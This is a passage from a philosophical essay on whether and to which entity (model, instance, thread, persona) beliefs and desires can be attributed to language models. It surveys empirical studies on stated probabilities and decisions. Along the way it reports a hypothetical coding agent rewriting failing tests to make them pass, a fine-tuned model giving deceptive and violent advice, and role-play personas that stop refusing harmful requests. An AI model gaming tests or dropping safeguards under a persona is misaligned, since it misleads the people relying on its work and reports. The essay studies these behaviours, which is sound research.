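Smolin and Wilder infer a model's beliefs from its answers, whereas Dennett's predictor starts from the system's situation. A model with a false belief can therefore pass Smolin and Wilder's test, as long as its answers fit that belief.

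### Sixteen answers about each case

Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model reads a profile of a patient from an American health survey and answers questions about chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model is given only the information available to one innocent player and assesses another player. In the third, the model reads a description of a social-science survey experiment and forecasts which of two groups gave higher answers on average.

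The nine models tested ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model gave 16 outputs for each case. One was a probability between 0 and 1. Two were multiple-choice answers about how likely something was, one with options in words and the other with ranges of probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. For twelve of these, the model was told how much risk justified acting, and for the other it had to decide that itself.

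The twelve decisions form four sets of three. In each set, the prompts pose the same decision in different terms. In one set, for example, the model should act if the patient's chance of having the disease, *p*, is above one third:

- The first prompt says to screen her if *p* is at least 33.3%.
- The second says that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. The expected cost of not screening is then 2*p* and that of screening is 1 − *p*, so screening is cheaper when *p* is above one third.
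- The third offers a bet that wins two points if she has the disease and loses one if she doesn't. Its expected value is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above one third.

The other sets replace the 2 with 4, 9 or 19, which lowers the threshold to 20%, 10% or 5%. A system that has one belief about the patient and cares only about the expected result should answer all three prompts in a set the same way.

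### From a belief to a decision

For each kind of yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder relate the belief to the action by this equation:

logit Pr(act) = α + β logit(*z*)

Here *z* is the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the patient has the disease. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β from the model's behaviour. α sets how readily the model acts, and β sets how sharply its behaviour changes with its belief. They require β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely.

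Suppose α is 1.39 and β is 2. The odds of acting are then four times the square of the odds of the belief. A belief of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, so the odds of acting are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. A belief of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, so the odds of acting are 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. The model's threshold, the belief at which it is equally likely to act or not, is one third. In general, the threshold is the belief whose logit is −α/β.

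A model can have the same threshold but apply it much more strictly. The right-hand column shows this case, with β = 10 and α = 6.93.

| Belief *z* | Probability of acting, β = 2 | Probability of acting, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

These values of α and β are invented, but they illustrate a difference that Smolin and Wilder found. Weaker models were more likely to act when their inferred belief was higher, but the relationship was noisy. Stronger models came closer to following a rule of acting whenever that belief passed a threshold.

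The probability a model states is also a noisy sign of its belief. Smolin and Wilder assume that stated probabilities average out to *z*, which puts *z* on the same scale as a probability.

To predict a new answer, an observer first uses Bayes' rule to infer *z* from the answers she has. Suppose only two beliefs are possible, 0.2 and 0.5, and they are equally common. With α and β as in the first example, a model with the lower belief recommends screening 20% of the time, and one with the higher belief 80% of the time. If the model recommends screening, there is an 80% chance that it has the higher belief. The chance that it will answer yes to another question with the same α and β is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, up from 0.5 before she saw any answers.

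This would prove nothing if *z* could affect the answers in any way, because a single number could encode all sixteen answers in its digits. Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only simple curves that always rise with the belief.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on one group of cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the answers about likelihood from the decisions.

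They scored the predictions in two ways. Concordance measures whether the predictions put cases in the right order. For example, if a model chose to screen one patient and not another, the prediction should have been higher for the one it screened. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ordering would score 1. The other score, *R*², is 0 if the predictions are no better than giving each question's average answer every time, and 1 if they are perfect.

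For highly capable models, concordance ranged from 0.8 to 0.95 and *R*² from 0.6 to 0.9. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general ability. Smolin and Wilder tried inferring two numbers for each case instead of one, and allowing more flexible curves. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions, so there is no sign that they missed a second quantity that affects the answers.

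For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. If the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. A doctor who wants to predict what a strong model will advise in such cases can therefore learn most of what she needs by asking it for a probability. This works much less well for weak models.

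Smolin and Wilder next checked whether each model's threshold matched the one in its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra came close, and its threshold was almost the same across the three ways of posing a decision. Weaker models' thresholds were further from the instructed ones and changed with the wording. Models often needed a stronger belief to act when the prompt presented the action as a bet. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is irrational, since someone who dislikes risk would also be reluctant to bet.

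A model can contradict itself and still be predictable from one belief. Suppose it believes that a patient has a 30% chance of disease. If it recommends screening when the chance is above 20%, but accepts an equivalent bet only when the chance is above 40%, it will recommend screening her and decline the bet. An observer who knows the belief and both thresholds can predict both answers. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief in this sense, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

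### Predicting decisions of an unfamiliar kind

In these tests, the observer had already seen examples of each kind of decision. Smolin and Wilder then made the test harder by using the same α and β for all three ways of posing a decision and including the instructed threshold, τ, in the equation:

logit Pr(act) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

An observer can now predict a decision she has never seen the model make if she can work out the decision's threshold. If α is 0 and β is 2, a belief of 0.5 and a threshold of one third give a probability of 0.8, as before. Lowering the threshold to one tenth raises the probability to 0.99.

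Smolin and Wilder fitted this equation to two of the three wordings and tested it on the third. They did the same with the three subjects, and also combined the two tests. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and *R*² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate. An observer who learned the equation from a strong model's medical advice could use it to predict how the model would vote in Werewolf.

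These harder tests help answer the objection that *z* only summarises the case. Any system that responds consistently to risk factors will both state a higher probability for an elderly patient with high blood pressure and be more likely to screen her, so a hospital's risk calculator with an adjustable threshold could pass the medical test perfectly. But a rule about age and blood pressure can't predict votes in Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder also found that answers given after the same stretch of reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers given after different reasoning about the same case, so *z* isn't just a fixed property of the case.

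But they compared their predictions with each question's average answer, not with the predictions of a mechanical rule based on the patient's details. Their results show that attributing a belief predicts a great deal, but they don't show how much better it predicts than the best mechanical alternative.

The tests were also narrow, since each concerned one decision about one yes-or-no question, and all the instructed thresholds were one third or lower. But a programmer would like to predict her coding agent over hundreds of steps, as its beliefs change with every file it opens. The analysis excludes cases in which a model failed to give all 16 answers in a usable form. This hardly affected most of the models, but it removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

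Smolin and Wilder do not claim that the beliefs are real, and say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are. An interpretationist can use the results as evidence that attributing beliefs to some models predicts their behaviour well.

### Models that bet against their own forecasts

Other researchers have found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, a retitled version of their paper on how models respond to challenges, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) had seven models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers first measured each model's confidence in the answer. In a separate prompt, they gave it the market's odds and $100 to bet. A model that is 60% confident of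 "yes" when the market probability is 45% should bet on "yes".

At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own forecast favoured, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often chose the wrong side in most cases. The task wasn't too hard for them, since when offered bets on a fair coin at plainly wrong odds, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, and GPT-4o mini always picked the right side.

Random error can't explain why a model would choose the wrong side more than half the time, but a change of belief could. Pal and colleagues measured the model's confidence before it saw the market's odds, and the betting prompt told it to form its own estimate after seeing them. A model that first said 60% might lower its estimate to 40% after seeing that the market's odds were 45%, and bet on "no". Its bet would match its new belief but count as a contradiction of the old one. Pal and colleagues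 also found that the side a model bet on was correlated, at around 90%, between two versions of the task with different goals. This would be expected if the bets followed some belief other than the one they measured, though a simple habit, such as betting against the favourite, could also produce it.

Asking the model for its probability after showing it the odds would help settle this. Smolin and Wilder's bets avoid the problem because their four payoffs were the same in every case and so carried no information about a particular patient.

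The results of a second experiment by Pal and colleagues are harder to explain by a change of belief. They asked models trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII officially recognised as Christian in 1592, and offered them a reliable search tool to use only if they were unsure. A model should search more often when its confidence is low. Most did, but the relationship between confidence and searching was only moderate, and for some models it was close to zero, including Mistral Small when the researchers asked it how confident it was.

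This finding conflicts with the idea that every language model's stated confidence predicts what it will do. It conflicts less with Smolin and Wilder's results, because they also found weak models hard to predict. But Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of their strongest models, was sometimes less consistent than much smaller ones. Consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance, but only 0.17 with calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

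Smolin and Wilder found a clearer improvement as models became more capable. The two studies tested none of the same models, so comparing them can't show whether the newer models are more coherent or Smolin and Wilder's test was easier.

### What a stated probability leaves out

Smolin and Wilder usually infer a belief from many answers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to a single stated probability in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They had four models diagnose patients in four medical settings, including heart disease, diabetes and fever in children. In one prompt, a model stated the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. The researchers asked whether any roughly rational agent could believe the stated probability and still make those decisions.

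They didn't assume that the model had any particular goals. It could count a missed diagnosis as twice as bad as a false alarm, or ten times as bad. But they didn't let its preferences depend on the patient's description, because that would allow trivial goals that fit any behaviour. An agent with any preferences of this kind has to meet two conditions.

The first requirement is that once we know the model's stated probability, knowing its decision as well doesn't help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose the model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses half of them. If 40% of the diagnosed patients have the disease but only 20% of the others do, its decisions reflect information about the patients that its stated probability left out.

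All sixteen combinations of model and medical setting failed this test, though the failures were often small. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and about 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model must shift toward decisions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Nine of the sixteen combinations clearly met it. Six showed no violation but may have had stretches where the decisions didn't change as they should. Only one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, clearly violated it.

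Yamin and colleagues proved that a model's behaviour meets both conditions if and only if some roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs would behave the same way. Meeting the conditions wouldn't prove that a model is reporting honestly, because a sophisticated enough model could choose reports and decisions that fit together.

These results are closer to Smolin and Wilder's than the failures suggest. Both studies find that a strong model's stated probability carries most, but not all, of the information that guides its decisions. When Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from all sixteen answers, the decisions of highly capable models revealed little about the truth beyond what the inferred belief did. By their measure, the remaining link between decisions and truth was less than 5% of the outcome's frequency. This test is easier to pass because the decisions help determine the inferred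 belief.

A stated probability may also predict a model's behaviour better than it predicts the truth. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Their confidence tracked their commitment to an answer more than whether it was right. Reported confidence is therefore less useful to a patient who wants a diagnosis than to an observer who wants to know what the model will do.

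### Beliefs that break the laws of probability

A system's beliefs might predict its actions well even if they violate the rules of probability. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of diabetes and a 50% chance of being someone who exercises, and that her risk of diabetes is 10% if she exercises and 30% if she doesn't. The last three estimates imply an overall risk of 20%, not 30%. Yamin and colleagues tested models for such inconsistencies. The models were typically much less consistent than a statistical program fitted to the true probabilities, and no model did best throughout. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one.

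In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found similar failures in earlier models, whose judgments often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's. Smolin and Wilder use this similarity to defend attributing beliefs to models. People also give different answers when a question is reworded, yet it is still useful to say what they believe. The comparison shows that attributed beliefs can be useful even when probability judgments are incoherent, but they are useful for a given model only if they predict what it does.

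The results also depend on whether the model can see its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities gathered in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, where a model can read its earlier answers and adjust the next one to fit. Each of Smolin and Wilder's prompts set out the case afresh, so the agreement they found is harder to explain this way.

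Beliefs should also change correctly when new evidence arrives. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models answering without reasoning first did not update accurately by Bayes' rule, regardless of model family or release year. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow the rule more consistently. These findings are compatible, because a model can follow the rule more consistently than others and still update inaccurately.

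Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some changed the model's beliefs almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities were wrong to begin with, so combining them correctly gave a worse answer.

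For example, suppose a model estimates that 10% of patients have a disease and that a certain symptom is nine times as common among them as among other patients. By Bayes' rule, these estimates imply that a patient with the symptom has a 50% chance of having the disease. If the symptom is really only three times as common, the correct probability is 25%. If the model gives 30%, it violates Bayes' rule but is closer to the truth than if it had given 50%.

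Smolin and Wilder measured whether a belief predicts a model's other answers about the same case, not whether the model reached that belief correctly, so their results don't conflict with this. In the example, an observer predicting the model should attribute to it the 30% belief it ends up with rather than the 50% it ought to have. Dennett's starting assumption of ideal rationality would give 50%, so the observer has to learn the 30% figure from the model's answers.

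### Whether models have stable preferences

Most of these experiments test beliefs far more thoroughly than desires. In twelve of Smolin and Wilder's thirteen decisions, the prompt specifies which threshold to use or what is at stake. This tests whether the model follows instructions, but provides little evidence of what desires it would have without them.

The remaining decision tells us more about the model's preferences, because the model has to choose how much risk justifies a test. A model that starts recommending screening at a 10% chance of disease is acting as if missing a sick patient were nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. If it used the same threshold when the question was reworded and for other diseases of similar severity, that would be evidence of a stable preference.

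Yamin and colleagues also set out at first to study stable preferences. In their later version, they test only whether some set of preferences would explain a model's decisions, and that set could differ for each disease. A stronger test would infer the model's preferences from its decisions about heart disease and use them to predict its decisions about diabetes.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) comes closer to testing a desire. In its experiment, models chose whether to accept contracts that could gain or lose them money. The researchers assumed that a rational agent would prefer more money to less but might dislike risk. They then worked out how much each model would have to value different amounts of money for its choices to make sense, given the chances of success it had reported. Every model would have to value more money above less, so the models' choices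 were approximately rational given their own estimates.

This requirement is mild, because a very cautious agent and a reckless one would both meet it. Meeting it also doesn't show that the models would pursue money in a different setting.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model it tested was overconfident when reporting its chances of success, and that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. A programmer might expect her coding agent to stop and ask for help when its plan is failing. She may be right that it wants to avoid a serious failure, but still be wrong about what it will do because it thinks it is about to succeed.

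Some models report doubt about an answer but don't act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examined models that could decline to answer and were penalized for wrong answers. Their stated confidence was informative about whether they were right, but they mostly didn't use it to decide when to decline. They kept answering even when the penalties were high and declining would have given a better result.

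If the models keep answering however high the penalty gets, a habit of answering predicts their behaviour just as well as the explanation that they want to answer more than they want to avoid penalties. The habit explanation also doesn't require attributing desires to them. Smolin and Wilder's strongest model did change its threshold as the stakes changed, so not every model fails this way.

Researchers can also test preferences by offering choices in which several things matter at once. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two profiles that differed by degree on several attributes, to examine whether their choices followed a systematic structure. A stable preference should let an observer predict how a model will choose between profiles it hasn't seen. For example, if the programmer's agent accepts slower code to avoid errors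 in one project, she could predict that it will make the same trade in the next. Whether she should expect this from every instance of the model, or only from the one she has been using, depends on what the preference belongs to.

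## Which entity the beliefs and goals belong to

If a language model says it would rather have slow code than errors, it is less clear whose preference that is than if a colleague had said it, because a company runs the same trained network in thousands of conversations at once, and each conversation can change what the system says and does. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation problem. They point out that it arises even for someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction, since she still has to decide which outputs to treat as coming from the same believer.

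### Two sessions with one model

Suppose the programmer and a colleague each open a session with the same coding agent to work on the same failing test. The programmer shows the agent a log with a wrong date, and in her session it concludes that the fault is in the date code. Her colleague shows it a different log, and in his session it concludes that the date code is fine and the fault is in the database code. What someone should expect next depends on which entity they think holds the belief.

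| Holder of the belief | What it is | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, which is the same in both sessions | The same repair in both, or nothing definite, because the two conclusions conflict |
| Physical instance | One piece of hardware running the network | The conclusion that machine last reached, in whichever session it handles next |
| Virtual instance | The network running on one conversation, on any hardware | Her session edits the date code and his edits the database code |
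| Persona | The stable character that both sessions present | Both try to fix the fault and report honestly, but the persona alone doesn't settle which file they edit |
| Group | Several instances that exchange messages about a shared task | One agreed repair, if the sessions share their logs |

Attributing beliefs to the virtual instance, or simply the instance, gives the right prediction about the files, but it doesn't help predict a third session that has seen neither log. For that, the programmer has to rely on what every session shares, such as knowledge of the programming language, and it is reasonable to attribute this knowledge to the model.

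A group of AI sessions is a candidate for having beliefs and goals only if treating it as one agent improves an observer's predictions. If two sessions share their logs and agree on a plan to fix some broken date code, the observer can predict that one of them will fix it without knowing which. If they work side by side without coordinating, attributing a belief to the pair doesn't improve the observer's predictions.

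### Hardware, instances and threads

The philosopher David Chalmers took up this question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He defines a "quasi-belief", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers as conceding that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that even a robotic vacuum cleaner with a map has them. Congdon thinks this makes the notion too undemanding to be of much use. But the notion lets Chalmers ask which entity has the quasi-beliefs without first settling what real belief requires or whether models have it.

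Chalmers wants to attribute the beliefs and desires to an entity that processes the user's messages, lasts through the conversation, forms a single system, and has coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. He rejects the model because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. He rejects the hardware because a company may process one turn of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many users' conversations at once.

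The instance avoids these problems, but some companies switch models during a conversation, for example to send a hard question to a slower model that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore settles on the "thread", a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. In the abstract of his 2025 Caltech lecture, *Identity and Consciousness in Large Language Models*, he calls the things we talk to "thread-bound quasi-agents". He compares them to the characters in the television series *Severance*, who have one self at work and another at home. Knowing that the home self has been told a secret doesn't help anyone predict what the work self will do, although the two share a body.

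Goldstein and Lederman, who assume interpretationism, reach a similar answer by considering prediction. As Beckmann and Butlin describe Goldstein and Lederman's view, the right entity is one whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, as long as we don't divide things up too finely. On this basis, they attribute beliefs and desires to instances rather than to the model. An instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever its prompt tells it to. In the example, both sessions want to repair the code, and they edit different files because their logs differ.

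Jonathan Birch (2025) argues that nothing persists through a conversation, because every turn is a separate event, often in a different data centre, and only a written record connects one turn to the next. He compares this to a doctor handing over to a successor, who has the notes but not the first doctor's mind. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post, replies that an online shopping cart also runs on many machines, and nobody thinks the cart is unreal. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) answer the doctor comparison by arguing that two runs of the same model are more like two doctors with identical memories and dispositions.

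This dispute makes little difference to the programmer, because her session will keep blaming the date code wherever the company processes its next step. But Birch's argument raises the question of whether the session carries anything forward besides its text. Beckmann and Butlin argue that it does, because a language model stores some of the results of its calculations at each position in the text and uses them when it produces later words.

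One example comes from research on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Researchers found that a feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line, and then steered the words leading up to "rabbit". If a different model takes over after "His hunger", it receives the words but not the stored calculations, so it has to form its own plan and may end the line with "habit". If the same model takes over on another machine, it can reread the text and rebuild almost exactly the same internal states.

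Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models contains two minds in succession, which favours the instance over the thread. The switch in their example is imaginary, and its effect would depend on what one wants to predict. If the model in the programmer's session has already written that the fault is in the date code, another model will read this and probably carry on from there. An observer can therefore attribute written beliefs to the thread, but she needs to attribute plans that the model hasn't yet written down to the instance.

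Congdon raises a harder case, in which two models write a reply together by alternating words. He hasn't tried it but expects the reply to be coherent. If he is right, someone talking to the pair might predict their reply well from a single set of beliefs, even though neither model's plan determines it. Congdon himself concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single words.

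### The role and the player

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan offers a different picture. His *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) warned that words like "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. As Beckmann and Butlin explain this family of views, a network trained on human writing can continue the speech of a doctor, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist, depending on the prompt. The network itself is very unlike an individual agent, and the characters are short-lived products of the role-play. Beckmann and Butlin also cite Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) for the suggestion that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with context.

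The stance can still be useful for predicting how a role will behave. Keeling and Street describe a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Someone who knows that the queen is intolerant can predict that she will snap at the bard when he speaks out of turn. But Keeling and Street say there are only two minds at the table, Roberta's and Callum's, because these explain the game more simply and robustly than four minds would. For instance, if Roberta has a train to catch at ten, the queen's desires won't help predict that the game will end early.

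Keeling and Street argue that attributing beliefs and desires to the character a chatbot plays is the only efficient way to predict a conversation with it. They conclude that the character is a real pattern in Dennett's sense and, if interpretationism is true, has a mind. They locate this mind in the exchange between the user and the network, so it could survive a change of model. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, instead treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. A user who plays along can make the same predictions as Keeling and Street without concluding that anything has the character's beliefs.

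Whether the character is more like the queen or more like Roberta depends on whether we can predict its behaviour better by treating something behind it as the agent. Berczi and Kim (2026), whose results Beckmann and Butlin summarise, found that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests. Voldemort would presumably help with a poisoning, so we predict the refusal better by supposing that a helpful assistant is playing him. In this case the stance applies to both, because the role is useful for predicting the tone of the conversation and the assistant for predicting where the performance stops.

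But on Shanahan's account the assistant is also a role, and there is no obvious further agent playing it. Berczi and Kim found that when they induced the Voldemort character more deeply, it no longer refused harmful requests. The assistant's values no longer predicted what the system would do, and Voldemort's predicted it better.

Congdon objects that if a single prompt can turn a model into a villain and reverse its quasi-beliefs, those quasi-beliefs depend too much on context to be psychological states. Experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), also summarised by Beckmann and Butlin, partly answer this objection. Models played historical figures such as Charles Darwin convincingly, but their internal representations of which statements were true stayed largely the same. So a prompt can change what a model says much more than it changes how the model represents the facts. However, Lampinen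 and colleagues (2026) found that a direction inside the network that marks claims as true or false does change with the character. The two findings may be compatible, because some ways of inducing a character seem to affect the network more deeply than others, but they show that what a model believes "underneath" is not always fixed.

### Personas as predictors of behaviour

For Beckmann and Butlin, a persona differs from a passing role because it recurs across conversations with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. According to Marks and colleagues (2026), a network learns many such characters from human writing, and later training makes it much more likely to present one of them, the helpful assistant.

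If personas matter, knowing which one is active should help an observer predict behaviour in unrelated situations. The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then expressed anti-human views and gave violent or deceptive advice when asked questions unrelated to programming, while models trained on secure code did not. An observer could predict this behaviour from the description "it now presents a malicious character", but not from "it has learned to write insecure code".

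Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for personas inside three open models. They asked each model to answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. Each record contained thousands of numbers, but 70% of the variation between roles lay along just four directions in one model, eight in another and 19 in the third. In all three, roles varied most along a direction running from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to characters such as ghosts and demons.

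They then tested whether a model's position along this direction affects what it does. In a long conversation, they gradually led Qwen 3 32B to talk about its own experience until it claimed to be conscious. As it did so, its internal activity drifted away from the assistant end. Pushing the activity back whenever it fell below a threshold made the claims of consciousness disappear. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the persona's internal signature also changed the behaviour.

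Gilg and colleagues (2026) found something similar for preferences. They identified a direction inside a network that indicates how much the network favours a task. In the default assistant, activity along this direction was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. In a malicious persona, it was high for the phishing email. Predicting which tasks a system will favour therefore requires knowing the persona as well as the model.

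Beckmann and Butlin use such results to propose two further candidates. On the "instance-persona" view, a mind is the part of an instance in which one persona is active, so a conversation that moves from the assistant to a character that claims to be conscious involves two minds. On the "model-persona" view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce a given persona, so every conversation with that persona is with the same mind. Suppose a user grows attached to such a character, loses her account, and gets the same model to produce the same persona again. It is natural to say that she has found the character again, and she can predict its values and manner from the earlier conversations, but she shouldn't expect it to remember her.

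Both views face objections. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railroad worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, but we usually say he remained the same person. Like Gage, a persona that appears halfway through a conversation has access to everything that happened before. To predict the instance's behavior, though, the observer can keep the beliefs she attributes to it and revise the goals, whether or not she calls it a new mind.

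The objection to the model-persona view is that it allows one mind to hold contradictory beliefs, as when the assistant believes one thing in the programmer's session and the opposite in her colleague's. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the mind has branches, and that a person can likewise believe different things at different times. Their reply may make the view coherent, but anyone predicting a repair still has to know which branch they are dealing with.

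Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona persists between turns. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had begun presenting itself as conscious and shifted the stored calculations for the model's own past turns about 15% toward the assistant, without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. The text was identical, so the difference must have come from the stored calculations. This counts against Birch's claim that only the written record connects the turns. But if the conversation moved to another machine that rebuilt those calculations from the text, the edit would presumably disappear.

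The laboratory work so far is mostly on a few personas in fairly small open models. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the model-persona view probably requires distinct personas with natural boundaries, and that the evidence for such boundaries is partial. If personas blend into one another, they may still be useful for predicting behaviour, but there would be no clear answer to how many minds a model contains.

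### Branching one model's reasoning

In the programmer's example, the two sessions disagreed because they had read different logs. Smolin and Wilder, who found that an inferred belief predicts many of a strong model's answers, also tested whether instances disagree when given the same information. They gave a model a case, such as a patient's profile, and asked it to reason about how likely the disease was, without telling it to commit to a number. For each case, they sampled five separate reasoning passages, then sampled five independent probability estimates from the end of each passage.

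They did this for 30 cases in each of the three subjects from their main study, with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. That gave 750 (30 × 5 × 5) stated probabilities per model and subject. Answers that followed the same passage were more alike than answers that followed different passages about the same case. The choice of passage typically explained about half the variance in a model's answers to a given case.

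An invented example shows how a share of one half affects predictions. Suppose a model's answers about a patient average 30% across all its reasoning passages, but an answer sampled after one particular passage is 40%. The best guess for another answer sampled after that passage would be 30% if only the model's general view mattered, and 40% if the passage determined the answer completely. With a share of one half, a simple estimate is halfway between, at 35%. If four answers after the passage averaged 40%, the estimate for a fifth would rise to 38%, because the observer would have better evidence of the answers that passage tends to produce.

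The calculation leaves out differences between cases, such as those between a healthy young patient and an old one with diabetes, so the result doesn't mean that half of what a model believes changes from one conversation to the next. The result is also a proportion, so it doesn't measure how much the answers change. The share could be one half whether the averages after the five passages ranged from 20% to 40% or only from 29% to 31%, as long as the answers after each passage varied in proportion.

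In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder measured how much the distinction between model and instance matters for prediction. They sampled 20 reasoning passages per case and asked all 16 of their questions after each one. Answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same passage, sometimes by a large margin. But answers that followed different passages often still predicted one another to some degree, so instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs about a case.

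These results support attributing beliefs at both levels. An observer who knows only the model can make a reasonable prediction, and she can improve it by finding out how the instance has reasoned. Two instances that had also read different evidence, like the programmer's and her colleague's, would probably differ more than these did. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have settled which entity holds the beliefs. A supporter of the model-persona view could describe the passages as branches of one mind.

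The experiments also don't separate the instance from the thread, because the same model wrote each passage and answered the questions. Researchers could test this by giving Gemma's reasoning to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek then gave the answers Gemma would have given, the text would mostly determine the answers, and an observer could predict the conversation without knowing which model would continue it. If the answers differed, she would need to know the model as well. Smolin and Wilder didn't vary the persona either, so their results don't show whether a belief the assistant formed would still predict another character's answers in the same conversation.

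## Explaining what an AI agent did by its reasons

Suppose the programmer correctly predicts that her coding agent will rewrite the three failing tests, and her colleague asks why it did. She could say that it wanted the tests to pass and saw that rewriting them was the easiest way. This is the agent's reason, and it explains why the act made sense from the agent's point of view. She could also say that its makers had rewarded the model in training whenever tests passed, without checking how it got them to pass. That explanation gives a cause, which is what produced the act, whether or not the act made sense to anyone.

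Donald Davidson (1963) argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* that a reason explains an act only if it helped cause the act. Suppose a man visits his aunt, who is ill and rich. Her illness and the chance of an inheritance are both good reasons to visit. If he went only for the money, then "he went because she was ill" is false, even though he knew she was ill. So the programmer's answer includes two claims: that rewriting the tests would serve the goal she attributes to the agent, and that the agent rewrote them because it had that goal. She can check the first by thinking about the agent's situation, but she needs evidence for the second.

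Her successful prediction is weaker evidence for her explanation than it seems. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. If training gave the agent a habit of editing whichever file makes an error message go away, it will behave in most projects just like an agent that wants the tests to pass. Someone who attributes that desire to it will then usually predict its behavior correctly but explain it wrongly.

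Even an interpretationist who thinks that having the desire is nothing more than being predictable in this way needs the same evidence as everyone else. The pattern she cares about includes what the agent would do in other circumstances, and the desire and the habit lead to different behaviour in some of them.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

To show that a belief or goal produced an act, we need to know what the system would have done without it. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson put language models in situations where the models sometimes did something worrying, listed the possible motives, and changed details of the situation to see which motive fitted.

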